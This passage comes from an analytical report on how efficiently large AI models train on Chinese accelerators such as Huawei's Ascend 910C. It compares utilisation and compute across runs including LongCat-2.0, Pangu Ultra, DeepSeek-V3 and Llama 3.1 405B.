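Some limits come from the hardware itself. The 910C's matrix units are fast, but its vector units, which handle operations such as normalisation, are weaker, so China Telecom's engineers designed their model to rely less on the vector units. Meituan named memory capacity as its main bottleneck. The lack of native 8-bit arithmetic reduces performance by up to a factor of two, and software updates can't add it to existing chips.

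Huawei's simulations give a rough estimate of the gains from better communication and load balancing. They assume that data exchanges overlap ideally with calculation and that work is spread evenly over the chips. A simulated training step takes 15.5 seconds, against 17.2 on the real cluster. Closing that gap would raise MFU only from 30 to about 33 per cent. Better software could still reduce the remaining losses, which come from things the simulation includes, such as idle time in the pipeline and the speed of individual operations on the chip.

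Weaker chips can also make software delays worse, because a cluster needs more of them to reach the same speed. If one ordinary processor sends work to its accelerator late, all the other accelerators wait, and a larger cluster has more processors that can be late. China Telecom reserved certain processor cores for training and moved background tasks elsewhere, which made training 1 to 2 per cent faster on 512 accelerators and 5 to 10 per cent faster on 8,192.

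Tests of single chips leave it unclear how efficient the 910C's software is. Blablová and Rahman cite a DeepSeek test in which the 910C reached about 60 per cent of the H100's performance. They take 60 per cent of the H100's rated peak and conclude that the 910C achieved about 80 per cent of its own. But in separate tests the H100 itself reached only 700 to 750 teraFLOP/s. If DeepSeek compared speeds achieved in practice, the 910C reached about 420 to 450 teraFLOP/s, less than 60 per cent of its peak, and its software looks much less efficient than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

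The tools are improving. In September 2026, Huawei published the code it uses to train its latest Pangu model, so other developers no longer have to start from their Nvidia code (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). But new chips may undo some of this progress. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* suggests that the Ascend 950's new architecture requires major software redesign, which may be one reason for the chip's slow adoption. Huawei reports good results from tests of the training version and expects many Chinese developers to start using it in 2027.

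Alibaba is also moving away from Nvidia. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số* reports that Alibaba is training its next models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head and expects most future models to depend entirely on Chinese chips. If Alibaba published utilisation and failure data from a large run on T-Head chips, it would help distinguish problems specific to Huawei from those common to all weaker chips.

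### Compared with the largest runs

The table compares the main runs with Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few very large runs on Nvidia chips whose developers have published detailed figures. Utilisation "by formula" leaves out attention computation and, for LongCat-2.0, assumes chips like the 910B.

| Model | Chips | Parameters (active) | Tokens | FLOP | Utilisation | Interruptions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
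| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17% of 8-bit peak, by formula | No rollbacks | DeepSeek |
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascends | 135 billion (all) | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Over 50% | – | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascends | 718 billion (39 billion) | – | – | 30%, or 15% by formula | – | Huawei |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 285 billion (17 billion) | – | – | – | – | China Telecom |
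| LongCat-2.0 | Over 50,000 Chinese accelerators | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | At most about 15%, by formula | No rollbacks | Meituan |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38–41% | 419 in 54 days | Meta |

Meituan used three times as many chips as Meta to do about a quarter of the arithmetic. Each of Meta's H100s did roughly six times as much arithmetic per day as each of Meituan's accelerators. The ratio between the H800 and the chips that trained Pangu Ultra MoE is the same.

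Larger runs exist, but their developers disclose less. xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 on a cluster of about 200,000 Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra, trained on TPUs, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's later models have probably used much more. LongCat-2.0 used a quarter as many chips as Grok 4 but a fiftieth of the compute, and a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP extrapolated for today's largest runs.

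The largest run on Chinese chips has also barely grown. LongCat-2.0 took about as much arithmetic in 2026 as Pangu Ultra did in 2025, while the largest runs worldwide have been growing about fivefold a year. This is partly because mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic for a given quality, so Meituan may not have needed a bigger run. But no published run has shown that Chinese chips can handle much more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

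At the per-chip speed of Pangu Ultra MoE's training run, 50,000 accelerators would need about 11 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would take about 2 million accelerators. The earlier estimate that a developer could match the largest runs with 37 per cent of the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 was based on 36 per cent utilisation, the share of peak speed that becomes useful work. At 15 per cent utilisation, the developer would need nearly 90 per cent of those chips. Using the Ascend 950's 8-bit arithmetic could reduce that number, as could training a dense model that reached Pangu Ultra's utilisation.
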